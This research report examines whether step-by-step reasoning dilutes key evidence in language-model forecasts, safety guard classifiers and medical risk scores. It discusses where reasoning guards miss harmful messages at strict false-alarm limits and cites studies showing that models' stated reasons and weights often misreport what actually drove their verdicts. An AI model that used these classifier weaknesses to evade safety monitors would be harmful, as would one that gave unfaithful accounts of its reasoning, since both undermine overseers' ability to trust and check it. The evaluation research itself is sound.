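The conditional-odds procedure came from superforecasters. The model first gives odds for the event, then thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds on the assumption that each is true, and finally settles on overall odds. The difficulty is that the related statements are not known to be true. Suppose the airline's chance of survival is 0.9, and would be only 0.5 if fuel prices doubled, which has a probability of 0.05. By the rules of probability,

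0.9 = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.92.

The original forecast already accounts for the possibility of expensive fuel, so thinking about fuel should not change it. But the procedure doesn't include estimating how likely the related statement is, or what the odds would be if it were false. A model that averages 0.9 and 0.5 to get 0.7 treats a hypothetical event as evidence, much as the averaging forecaster did with the blue planes.

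The individual forecasts with this prompt had a standard deviation of 20 points, so they did not cluster around the middle, even though their average of exactly 50% could suggest dilution. The harm must have come at least partly from forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

### Adding the news

These experiments could hardly have shown irrelevant facts diluting the key evidence, because the models had no news and so had few irrelevant facts to consider. There was also little evidence to weigh for some questions, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on December 15 than it had been a week earlier.

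The models also date from 2024, though newer ones are not necessarily much better when they see only the question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on roughly 1,500 recent, resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, even though some of the events happened before its training data ended. The paper also cites 2025 results from ForecastBench, in which expert forecasters beat the best models. Its own tests varied neither the reasoning nor the news, so they mainly show how little the question alone helps a model forecast.

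Karkar and Chopra gave 150 questions to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with the scratchpad alone and once with the scratchpad and up to ten news snippets from before the question was written. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on the 25 questions in each topic.

| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
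| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the overall figure is 64% without news and 62% with it. Each topic has so few questions that even the 14-point loss on entertainment amounts to between three and four questions per model.

Accuracy is the safer measure here because the probabilities seem to mix two meanings. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of yes that matched its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34. Some of the numbers must have been something else, probably the model's confidence in its answer, whether yes or no.

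In the examples that Karkar and Chopra print, news usually misled models by seeming more informative than it was. Without news, a model correctly answered no when asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It switched to yes after reading headlines that an increase was likely. Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. The model first correctly took MATS to be an academic program, but changed its answer after reading snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show. Those snippets replaced the relevant evidence with evidence about something else, rather than diluting it. Karkar and Chopra picked these cases to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

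Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, came closer to adding uninformative evidence. They tested small open models and found that retrieved news worsened the Brier score, and that adding five balanced articles per question worsened it further. Neither study compared prompts with and without an instruction to reason, so the results don't show whether reasoning made the extra text more or less harmful.

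### Multiplying the odds

A forecaster can also use a formula to combine many pieces of news into a final probability, as the AuditForecast system does in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). The model first looks for a suitable statistical method and uses it to calculate a base probability, such as the chance that a share price will end above some threshold, given how much the price usually moves. The model then lists factors that the calculation leaves out, drops any that the base probability already covers, merges those with a common cause, and gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier. The program multiplies the base odds by all of these multipliers, which is how the airline forecaster would apply Bayes' rule.

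A neutral fact gets a multiplier of 1, so the formula itself can't dilute the key evidence, but a model can still assign the wrong multipliers. If it gave five irrelevant facts about the airline a multiplier of 0.8 each, the odds would fall from 9 to 2.9 and the forecast from 0.90 to 0.75.

With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast scored 0.1225 on Polymarket questions from April and May 2026. An agent that searched the web and reasoned freely scored 0.1342, and the market's prices scored 0.1494. However, the model in AuditForecast differed from the agent in what it searched for as well as in how it reasoned, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. In a smaller test on 37 events, Cao and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time.

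| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Adjustments added to the probability, not multiplied into the odds | 0.0807 |
| Factors weighed in prose | 0.0815 |
| No check for overlap with the base probability | 0.0817 |
| No check for common causes | 0.0824 |

The third row is the most relevant to dilution. Here the model itself turned the evidence on the factors into a final probability, as it would at the end of a scratchpad. Its forecasts were slightly worse than the formula's, but a difference of 0.005 over 37 events could easily be chance. A Brier score also can't show whether the forecasts in prose were too moderate, as dilution predicts, or too extreme. Both checks seemed to help about as much as the formula did, which fits the suspicion that models risk double counting when they update step by step.

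Cao and colleagues also had a model judge the multipliers on stock questions after the outcomes were known. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. The rest overstated a factor much more often than they understated it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from dilution. But a correct multiplier can look too strong in hindsight. If a factor correctly raises even odds to 2 to 1, the less likely outcome will still happen a third of the time.

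The audit also found that the model sometimes left key evidence out of its formula, which matters more for this report's question. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was a main driver of the stock market's rise in April 2026, and the model's search summaries often mentioned it, but it became a factor in only about half of the forecasts that resolved on April 22. In the other half it had no multiplier, so the final step gave it no weight. Qwen3.8-27B made a similar mistake when it identified the more reliable source and then took no account of it. A formula makes such an omission easy to see afterwards but can't correct it.

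### More reasoning with the same news

To isolate the effect of reasoning, a study has to keep the model and its information the same. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) instead compared five different models on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. GPT-5.2, set to reason at great length, seemed the most overconfident, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur.

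The prompt called for an answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 probably often reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. Only one of its 300 numbers was below 50%. If these had been probabilities of yes, it would have answered yes almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the events happened. But 65.3% of its answers were right, so it must often have answered no and then reported its confidence in that no, which the scoring counted as a confident yes.

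Other studies vary how much a model reasons, but they usually change something else at the same time. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions. The agent that reasoned freely did markedly worse at low effort, while AuditForecast's performance stayed fairly stable. The number of web searches also changed with effort, so the free agent may have done worse more because it found less news than because it reasoned less.

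*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), offers an indirect comparison. They trained five copies of one open model on the same questions and rewarded each copy with a different scoring rule. As a by-product of this training, the copies wrote very different amounts. The copy that wrote the most, about 2,700 tokens per forecast, had the worst Brier score of the five (0.173), while the one that wrote the second most, about 1,100 tokens, had the best (0.165). These scores show no consistent link between length and accuracy.

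*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events, and found almost no overall correlation between reasoning effort and error across nine reasoning models (−0.01). Effort significantly affected one measure of accuracy in four of the nine. At low effort, one model gave no valid answer in 89% of cases because it used up its budget before it finished reasoning.

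The cleanest comparison comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news summaries and Kalshi market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 scored 0.188 at minimal effort, 0.187 at what appears to be medium effort, and 0.184 at high effort (lower is better). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.203 with reasoning off and 0.197 with it on. Both models scored slightly better with more reasoning, but the differences are no larger than each score's margin of error, about 0.006.

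Even this comparison doesn't include direct answers, since every model also had to give a short rationale with its forecast. The market prices also leave little room for reasoning to help or hurt, because a model could score 0.187 just by copying them.

More effort made the written reasoning look better but hardly improved the forecasts. On 100 of the events, another model graded from 1 to 5 how well each rationale combined its evidence. GPT-5's grade rose from 3.26 at minimal effort to 3.69 at medium and 4.14 at high.

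Yang and colleagues also show that the way a question is asked can make forecasts look sharpened. When they asked models the same yes-or-no question ten times and used the share of yes answers as the probability, GPT-5's Brier score on the 100 events worsened from 0.165 to 0.239. A model that considers an event 70% likely may say yes all ten times, which produces a forecast of 100%.

One of their findings does look like dilution. For outcomes that went on to happen, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, even though the market price was in the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the news made the models more conservative. If so, the models may have given less weight to the price, which was probably the best single cue. But they may instead have tended to give low probabilities to everything, and distinguishing the two explanations would require their forecasts for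 outcomes that did not happen. On average, models with both news and prices did slightly better than models with prices alone, so any reduction in the weight they gave the price did not hurt their forecasts much.

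## What does reasoning before the verdict do to safety judgments?

A safety system usually has to either block a message or let it through, whereas a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1. A guard model makes that decision by classifying a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as harmful or harmless. Many guards give the verdict directly, while some newer ones write out their reasoning first. Suppose a long, polite message about a chemistry course includes one line asking how to make a nerve agent. If a guard commented on every sentence, the harmless ones might dilute the evidence from that line, and the guard might find the message mostly harmless and let it through.

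Two common measures of quality can rank guards differently. Suppose two guards each judge 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. The first answers directly and flags 80 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 10%. The second reasons first and flags 90 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones. It gets 95% of its verdicts right, compared with 89% for the first.

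Many operators can't accept so many false alarms, because most of their users mean no harm. If they allow a false-positive rate of only 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 harmless messages, they have to raise the cutoff, which is the probability of harm at which the guard flags a message. The first guard assigned middling probabilities to most of its false alarms, so a moderately higher cutoff removes them, and it still catches 45 harmful messages. The second assigned probabilities near 100% to its 50 false alarms, so it needs a very high cutoff and catches only 15. The second guard is more accurate on average, but its recall is much lower when few false positives are allowed.

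Most studies of guards report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first guard's F1 is 57 and the second's is 75. Like accuracy, F1 doesn't measure cue weights.

### Training the same model both ways

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, made an influential case for guards that reason. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with the correct verdicts and had it write reasoning that led to each verdict. They then trained Llama models on this reasoning, with further training on cases the models got right only some of the time. Their largest guard scored about 21 points higher in F1 than LLaMA Guard 3, which gives its verdict directly. But the two guards had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a closer comparison, a small model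 trained on the reasoning scored 6.30 points higher than one trained on labels.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found no such gain with the same data and a base model of the same size. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, and another to write only the verdicts. Both models judged whether a request was harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether its response was harmful. Averaged over these tasks and three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The gain that Liu, Gao and colleagues found may therefore depend on how well they trained the model that wrote only verdicts.

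In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger models. They further trained three finished GuardReasoner models, either on reasoning and verdicts or on verdicts alone. The table combines the two studies.

| Starting model | Study | F1, verdict only | F1, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Na | 80.02 | 72.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Na | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | Liu, Li and colleagues | 81.50 | 82.04 |
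| GuardReasoner-3B | Liu, Li and colleagues | 82.98 | 82.78 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Liu, Li and colleagues | 82.95 | 83.61 |

The only large difference is for T5-base, an older and much smaller model. Na treats that result only as supporting evidence, because T5 may have had a separate problem. It was trained on correct reasoning, but during the test it had to build on its own text, where early mistakes could lead to more.

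Reasoning before the verdict raised F1 by 1 to 2 points in all three GuardReasoner models when they judged whether a chatbot had refused a request. When they judged whether requests and responses were harmful, it lowered F1 in four of six comparisons. The differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. The models had also already learned to reason, so their verdict-only versions may have kept some benefit from that.

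Liu, Li and colleagues got their best results from a third kind of training, in which the guard takes a few internal steps before the verdict without writing anything. Its F1 scores were 82.69, 84.41 and 85.02 for the three model sizes. Extra computation may therefore help a guard even when written reasoning does not.

### Verdicts settled in advance

Na concludes that a reasoning guard's verdict is set before it writes its reasoning, which then justifies that verdict. This would explain why reasoning made so little difference. When Na had the guard write new reasoning several times for each input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal state at the end of the reasoning and applied it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 both near the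 start and at the end.

If that is right, the reasoning did not dilute the evidence behind these verdicts, because text written after a decision cannot change how much the evidence influenced it. The request for a nerve agent would count as much as in a direct answer.

However, a guard can give the same verdict every time even if the verdict depends on its reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper ten times should get 408 each time, but may still need the paper. Stable verdicts show that it rarely matters which version of the reasoning the guard writes, not that the guard could do without any. The nearly equal scores of the two Llama models are better evidence that it could do without reasoning, though the models might still give different verdicts on individual messages. The classifier's first reading was also taken early in the reasoning, not before it, and a steady average can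 hide rises for some messages and falls for others.

Even if the verdict is fixed, the score could still be diluted, as with the airline forecast. Na's result also doesn't rule out dilution while the guard reads the message, which would affect direct answers too.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) repeated the resampling with a guard that also accepts images. Resampling the reasoning changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. This guard scored higher than a verdict-only guard on harmful prompts (78.71 against 75.91) and slightly lower on harmful responses (76.56 against 77.31). The two guards had different base models, so these scores are weak evidence of the effect of reasoning itself.

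### Higher accuracy, lower recall

Na also compared guards at a strict threshold, a false-positive rate of 1%. A verdict-only guard caught 44.8% of harmful messages and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. But the verdict-only guard was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs labels instead of generating text, so the gap could come from the architecture. Na's training comparisons are also limited because they used one training recipe and no model larger than about 1.2 billion parameters.

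In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so differences in architecture could not explain the results. The models had to detect harmful content, and also answers that a source document did not support. The score was the probability of the verdict word. Reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the GuardReasoner data, recall on harmful content fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model without this training, it fell from 30.6% to 16.8%.

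Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarized confidence. With reasoning, most of the Llama model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more of them were between 0.3 and 0.7, so reasoning sharpened the scores rather than diluting them.

But polarized confidence can't by itself lower recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because that recall depends only on how the scores rank the messages. Suppose a harmful message scores 0.80 and a harmless one 0.60. Doubling the log-odds of both moves them to 0.94 and 0.69. The harmful message still ranks higher, so the operator can raise the cutoff. Recall falls only if some harmless messages come to rank above harmful ones, or if so many messages share the same score that no cutoff can separate them.

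Reasoning generally improved the overall ranking, making a random harmful case more likely to outscore a random harmless one, but it worsened the ranking among the highest scores, where a strict cutoff falls. A likely explanation is that the guard's reasoning follows a single line of argument. In one example, the guard's estimate of the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A few such messages hardly affect average accuracy, but they can account for all the false alarms that a strict cutoff allows. Similarly, the 5% of verdicts that changed in Na's resampling is small for accuracy but could matter a great deal at a 1% false-alarm limit.

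Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores of all false positives, the harmless messages that the model ended up flagging, and found that the average rose steadily during the reasoning. They take this as a sign that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. But the average includes only harmless messages that ended with a score above 0.5, so it would tend to rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random. Tracking all harmless messages would be a fairer test.

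Reasoning did not always reduce recall. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false alarms on that set to begin with. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the score. When QwQ-32B generated a confidence score from 0 to 100, reasoning raised its average recall on harmful content from 10.0% to 15.5%. Both figures are lower than those from scores based on word probabilities, probably because many messages get the same number. The two kinds of score ranked messages similarly overall, so coarse scores can greatly reduce recall at a strict threshold even when the general ranking is good.

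None of this shows which parts of a message gained or lost influence. A guard might become certain because it gives the decisive line more weight, or because it misinterprets a harmless line as sinister. Changing individual parts of the messages would have distinguished these two explanations, but Chegini and colleagues did not do this.

### Gains from written critiques

Reasoning can help a general model not trained as a guard. When Liu, Gao and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its F1 rose from 70.00 to 78.00 on harmful prompts and from 69.41 to 74.45 on harmful responses. GPT-4 gained less than a point on each. These comparisons test the same model with and without the reasoning prompt, so they isolate the prompt's effect better than the comparison with LLaMA Guard 3 does.

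For trained guards, the benefit may come from learning from written explanations rather than from writing them before each verdict. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, trained a guard on verdicts followed by written explanations, called critiques. Its average F1 was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same base model trained on labels alone. This guard gives its verdict first, so the critique can't influence it. On one test set, the verdict-first guard was 81.2% accurate, compared with 79.1% for the label-only guard and 78.1% for a version that wrote the critique first.

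*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training a guard on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When this guard answered directly, its F1 was 1–3% higher than that of a guard trained only to answer directly. Explanations may teach a model which features of a message matter, and the model can use that knowledge without writing out its reasoning. These studies measured only accuracy, though, so it is a guess that training changed how the models weigh those features.

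The type of training also affects whether reasoning first helps. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that could give its verdict before or after an explanation. After the guard was trained on example answers, explaining first lowered F1 in all eight groups of tests, by up to 2.3 points. The guard may have had less practice with that order, since its main training put the verdict first. After they added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, explaining first did better in six of the eight groups. Most of the gains were small, but on prompts in many languages explaining first raised F1 from 76.46 to 79.34.

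*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) likewise found that adding simple reasoning to ordinary training on examples lowered scores on nearly every test, in one case from 81.25 to 52.61. Training on examples of reasoning may teach a guard to write plausible arguments without improving its verdicts, while rewarding correct verdicts favors arguments that lead to them.

Reasoning helps most when the guard has to apply a rule it has not seen before. Lin and colleagues gave models new rules in the prompt, such as a ban on products that violate intellectual property rights. Qwen3-8B caught 32% of the violations without thinking and 86% with thinking, and its precision was almost perfect in both cases. Qwen3-32B rose from 72% to 91%. The new rule was the decisive cue in these cases, and the smaller model often failed to act on it without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems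 to have given the key evidence more influence, as written reminders of the facts did for two Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A trained guard with fixed categories needs this help less because it has already learned the rules. *Safety Through Reasoning* also reports that reasoning has a clearer advantage when the safety categories differ from those in training.

### Irrelevant details in medical risk scores

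Studies of guards seldom add irrelevant facts to a message, but medical studies do. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go to hospital. They made up 50 patients with 15 clinical features each, then added, five at a time, up to 50 details such as eye color, a liking for chocolate and favorite music. There were no real outcomes to compare with the scores, so the study measures the scores' stability, not their accuracy.

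Risk scores changed when Panda and colleagues added these details, with the largest change after the first five. For GPT-4o mini, the changes kept growing as the list got longer under all four prompts. But the researchers measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so their results don't show whether the scores moved toward the middle.

Some of the change must also be due to chance. Panda and colleagues averaged five runs for each version of a patient. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, two such averages will typically differ by about 2.5 points even when the patient's description is identical. The original version's change is zero by definition because it is compared with itself, so the first step exaggerates the effect of the first five details. Random variation might also explain some of the later growth, since the models' answers became less consistent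 as the lists got longer. A second set of five runs on the original version would show how much change to expect from chance alone.

The models also explained their scores by listing how much each feature contributed. They often gave irrelevant details about as much weight as clinical ones, and justified doing so. One model subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual, as a possible sign of social connection, and added 0.5 for having a driver's license, as a "potential barrier to accessing care". If these lists reflect how the models reached their scores, the models misweighted the evidence, but nobody checked whether the lists are accurate.

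The study doesn't show whether asking for more reasoning made the problem worse, because it varied the style of the prompt and never compared answers with and without reasoning. A prompt that called for formal logic produced the least stable scores. Panda and colleagues suggest that this is because it told models to put a number on every feature, which would fit the worry about scratchpads. But the prompt that produced the most stable scores, which asked for a clinical expert's judgment, also required contributions that added up exactly to the score, so listing a contribution for every feature can't be the whole explanation.

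### Tone and treatment advice

Irrelevant features of a patient's writing can also affect a model's advice. In *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Zewe describes how MIT researchers altered patients' messages but kept the clinical facts. They added typos, extra spaces, or anxious or colorful language, or changed the signs of a patient's gender. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive a resource such as a lab test. All nine kinds of change made the models 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise managing at home. The researchers did not vary how much the models reasoned.

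A patient's tone might tell a doctor something, so a good judge shouldn't necessarily ignore it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models with physicians. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the researchers made the language more colorful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points. The models' errors here tended toward unnecessary care, the opposite of the earlier experiment, so style doesn't consistently push errors in one direction.

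The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the change. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. The models' losses show that style influenced the advice, which is misweighting, but not that style weakened the influence of the symptoms.

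Gourabathina and colleagues included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, but they did not switch reasoning on and off either. R1 appears to come from the same Qwen family as Qwen2.5-32B. It lost less than Qwen2.5-32B on whether to manage at home (0.7 points against 6.9) and whether to visit a clinic (12.5 against 16.3), but more on tests and referrals (19.5 against 15.6). (The paper gives R1's overall loss as 14.2 points, though these three figures average 10.9.) The two models also differ in their training, so even a consistent gap would not have shown the effect of reasoning itself.

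## How can dilution be tested for and corrected?

A researcher can isolate the effect of reasoning by giving one model four versions of the same case. Each version either includes or omits the irrelevant facts, and the model either answers directly or reasons step by step first. All four versions end with the same request for a percentage, and each runs in a new conversation so the model can't repeat an earlier estimate. The table shows invented results for the airline whose lender renewed its credit.

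| | Key evidence alone | With irrelevant facts | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Step-by-step answer | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The extra loss due to reasoning is 1.15 − 0.35, or 0.80. Comparing only the two forecasts that include irrelevant facts would give 0.54. This is too low because reasoning made the forecast more extreme when the key evidence stood alone, which offsets part of the loss in that comparison.

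Sharpening could also produce an extra loss. If reasoning doubled every log-odds value, it would double the loss too, even though the irrelevant facts removed the same share of the total. So it helps to compare shares as well. If the odds were even before any evidence, the irrelevant facts removed 20% of the log-odds from the direct answer and 57% from the step-by-step answer, so sharpening alone can't explain the difference.

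Extreme answers need care, because going from 99% to 99.9% moves the log-odds by 2.3, slightly more than the credit renewal should. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) limits answers to between 0.5% and 99.5% before taking logarithms.

### Ruling out other explanations

Irrelevant facts can lower a forecast by diluting the key evidence or by making the model more pessimistic in general. Mirror cases, in which the key evidence points the other way, can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the lender refuses the credit, and the step-by-step forecast without irrelevant facts is 0.12. Adding those facts would raise the forecast to about 0.30 under dilution but lower it to about 0.04 under general pessimism. The gap in log-odds between the favorable and unfavorable cases measures how much weight the model gives the credit news. That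 gap would shrink from 4.0 to 1.7 under dilution but stay at about 4.0 under pessimism.

The extra text also makes the prompt longer, and length alone could do harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) controlled for this by keeping the total length fixed and changing only the kind of filler. The passages were all about 100–150 tokens long. Some repeated a sentence about green grass and a blue sky, some came from random Wikipedia articles, and some were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. The same control in the airline test would replace the irrelevant facts with filler of equal length. If the filler caused the same loss, length would be the likely cause. The sentence that introduces each fact should also stay the same, because a model might reasonably trust "Here is something else you learned" more than "Someone said that". *Hearsay or Fact?* compares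 these two wordings.

Researchers should use data to check that the supposedly irrelevant facts are irrelevant. For example, they could check in the records of real airlines that blue planes are equally common among survivors and failures, both for airlines that got credit and for those that didn't. They need to check each group separately because a fact can predict the outcome by itself but add nothing once the key evidence is known, as stress did in the students' records. Alternatively, they could add a randomly chosen fact to a real case, which guarantees that the fact can't predict the outcome. But unless the model is told that the fact was chosen at random, it may sensibly use a fact that is usually informative. Jhang avoided this problem in one experiment by telling models that a number came from an unrelated random-number generator.

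Repeated samples show how much of a change is due to chance. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, 20 runs of each of the four versions give the extra loss a standard error of 0.22. That is precise enough to clearly detect an extra loss of 0.80, but not one of 0.3. The test should also cover many airlines, because more runs of one case don't show what happens in others.

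Finally, researchers should check whether the original forecast was right, either against real outcomes or by writing cases for which Bayes' rule gives the answer. In one of Jhang's tasks, a test detects 90% of true cases and gives false alarms in 10% of the others. If the base rate is 1%, 10% or 30%, the correct probability after a positive result is 8%, 50% or 79%. Jhang plots the log-odds of the model's answers against the log-odds of the base rates. The slope should be 1, and a lower slope means that the model gives the base rate too little weight. The slope alone can't show that the answers are right, because the line should also have an intercept of 2.2, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 9. When the models answered directly, they came so close to the correct line that there was little error left to measure. A test for dilution should therefore describe the evidence in prose instead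 of giving exact probabilities.

### Estimating the weights

The four-version test shows whether one piece of evidence loses influence, but not which other facts gain it. A researcher needs to estimate the weight of every fact to identify those. Psychologists estimate such weights by regression on a judge's decisions, as in the lens model studies, and call this policy capturing.

The estimates are clearest when the cues vary independently, unlike in the grade task, where stress and study hours rose together. For example, four yes-or-no facts about an airline make 16 possible combinations. The weight of the credit renewal is the average log-odds for the eight airlines that got the renewal minus the average for the eight that didn't. Every other fact is equally common in both groups, so it can't distort the comparison.

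To reveal dilution, the number of facts has to vary as well as their content. Birnbaum (1976) found that the effect of one cue on people's intuitive predictions shrank as the number of available cues grew, which fits averaging and not adding. A regression can include this effect:

L = b₀ + b₁K + b₂N + b₃(K × N).

L is the log-odds of the forecast, K is 1 if the lender renewed the credit and −1 if it refused, and N is the number of irrelevant facts. The weight of the credit news is b₁ when there are no irrelevant facts, and each irrelevant fact changes it by b₃. Dilution makes b₃ negative, while general pessimism appears in b₂. Fitting the equation separately to direct and step-by-step answers shows whether step-by-step reasoning makes b₃ more negative. The equation assumes that every irrelevant fact changes the weight by the same amount. This assumption is worth checking because, under averaging,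 each additional fact would have a smaller effect than the last.

This kind of regression misses cues that nobody coded and, as Weller and Barkett warn, combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't express. It can also miss a real weight if the sample is too small. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* criticizes studies that treat a statistically nonsignificant weight as proof that the judge ignored the cue.

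How a researcher changes a cue also affects the result. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models choose financial advisors for invented clients and rate the risk of invented prompts from 1 to 5. With two Claude models, replacing the factor the model ranked most important with a contrasting one changed the answer 62% of the time, while blanking it out changed it 53% of the time. In the risk task, replacing a risky passage with another expression of the same kind of risk changed the score about 30% of the time. A changed answer therefore means little until the researcher knows how often rewording alone would change it.

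### Why not ask the model for its weights?

People's reports of their own weights can be quite accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Some participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them (0.75, 0.82 and 0.52).

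Other studies are less encouraging. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights parents reported would have led to a different school in 16% of choices. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* found that doctors' ratings of what had influenced them matched the information they had looked up rather than the information they had used. A reader of a scratchpad could make a similar mistake, because a fact that gets a whole paragraph may have had no effect on the answer.

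A mismatch doesn't always mean that people misunderstand themselves. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare an estimate from a person's judgments with one from the person's description, and either estimate could be wrong. The result also depends on how researchers measure the attributes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who rated AI responses. Those who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to responses that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality.

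For language models, the evidence against relying on self-reports is stronger. Pawar and colleagues asked eight model configurations for the three factors that most influenced each answer, then changed the factors one at a time. In 58% of the advisor choices and 26% of the risk ratings, a factor the model left out mattered more than one it named. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels about a response's source and how recent it was shifted model judges' verdicts, but none of their justifications mentioned the labels.

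In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters, each assigned random weights on five attributes. Early in training, the weights inferred from the model's choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but the weights the model reported correlated with the inferred weights at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. A model can evidently weigh cues accurately before it can describe how it weighs them.

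Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model trained in this way may only be recalling a learned fact about its preferences. That fact would describe how the model usually weighs evidence, so a report based on it might not reveal dilution in a particular case.

Self-reports are still useful for choosing which cues to vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict their behavior. Reasoning can also improve the reports. Pawar and colleagues also measured each factor's influence by keeping it and removing the others. By that measure, GPT-5.4 left out a more influential factor in 76% of advisor choices without reasoning and 40% at high reasoning effort. In the risk ratings, the rate fell from 25% to 3%.

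### Removing irrelevant text

The most direct correction is to remove the irrelevant facts before the model starts to reason. Gao and colleagues suggest that a filter has to be nearly perfect. Their models answered questions from a very long prompt in which one passage contained the answer. In a simplified account of how models distribute attention, the share that goes to this passage is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

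Here p is the share of distracting passages that are closely related to the question. Relative to the attention on the key passage, the distractors together would get a if none were closely related and b if all were, and the rest of the prompt gets c. As in the averaging rule, everything in the prompt shares a fixed total of attention. If a is 1, b is 50 and c is 0, the key passage gets 4% of the attention when half of the distractors are closely related. Lowering p from a half to a tenth raises the key passage's share only to 14%, while replacing all the closely related distractors with less related ones raises it to 50%.

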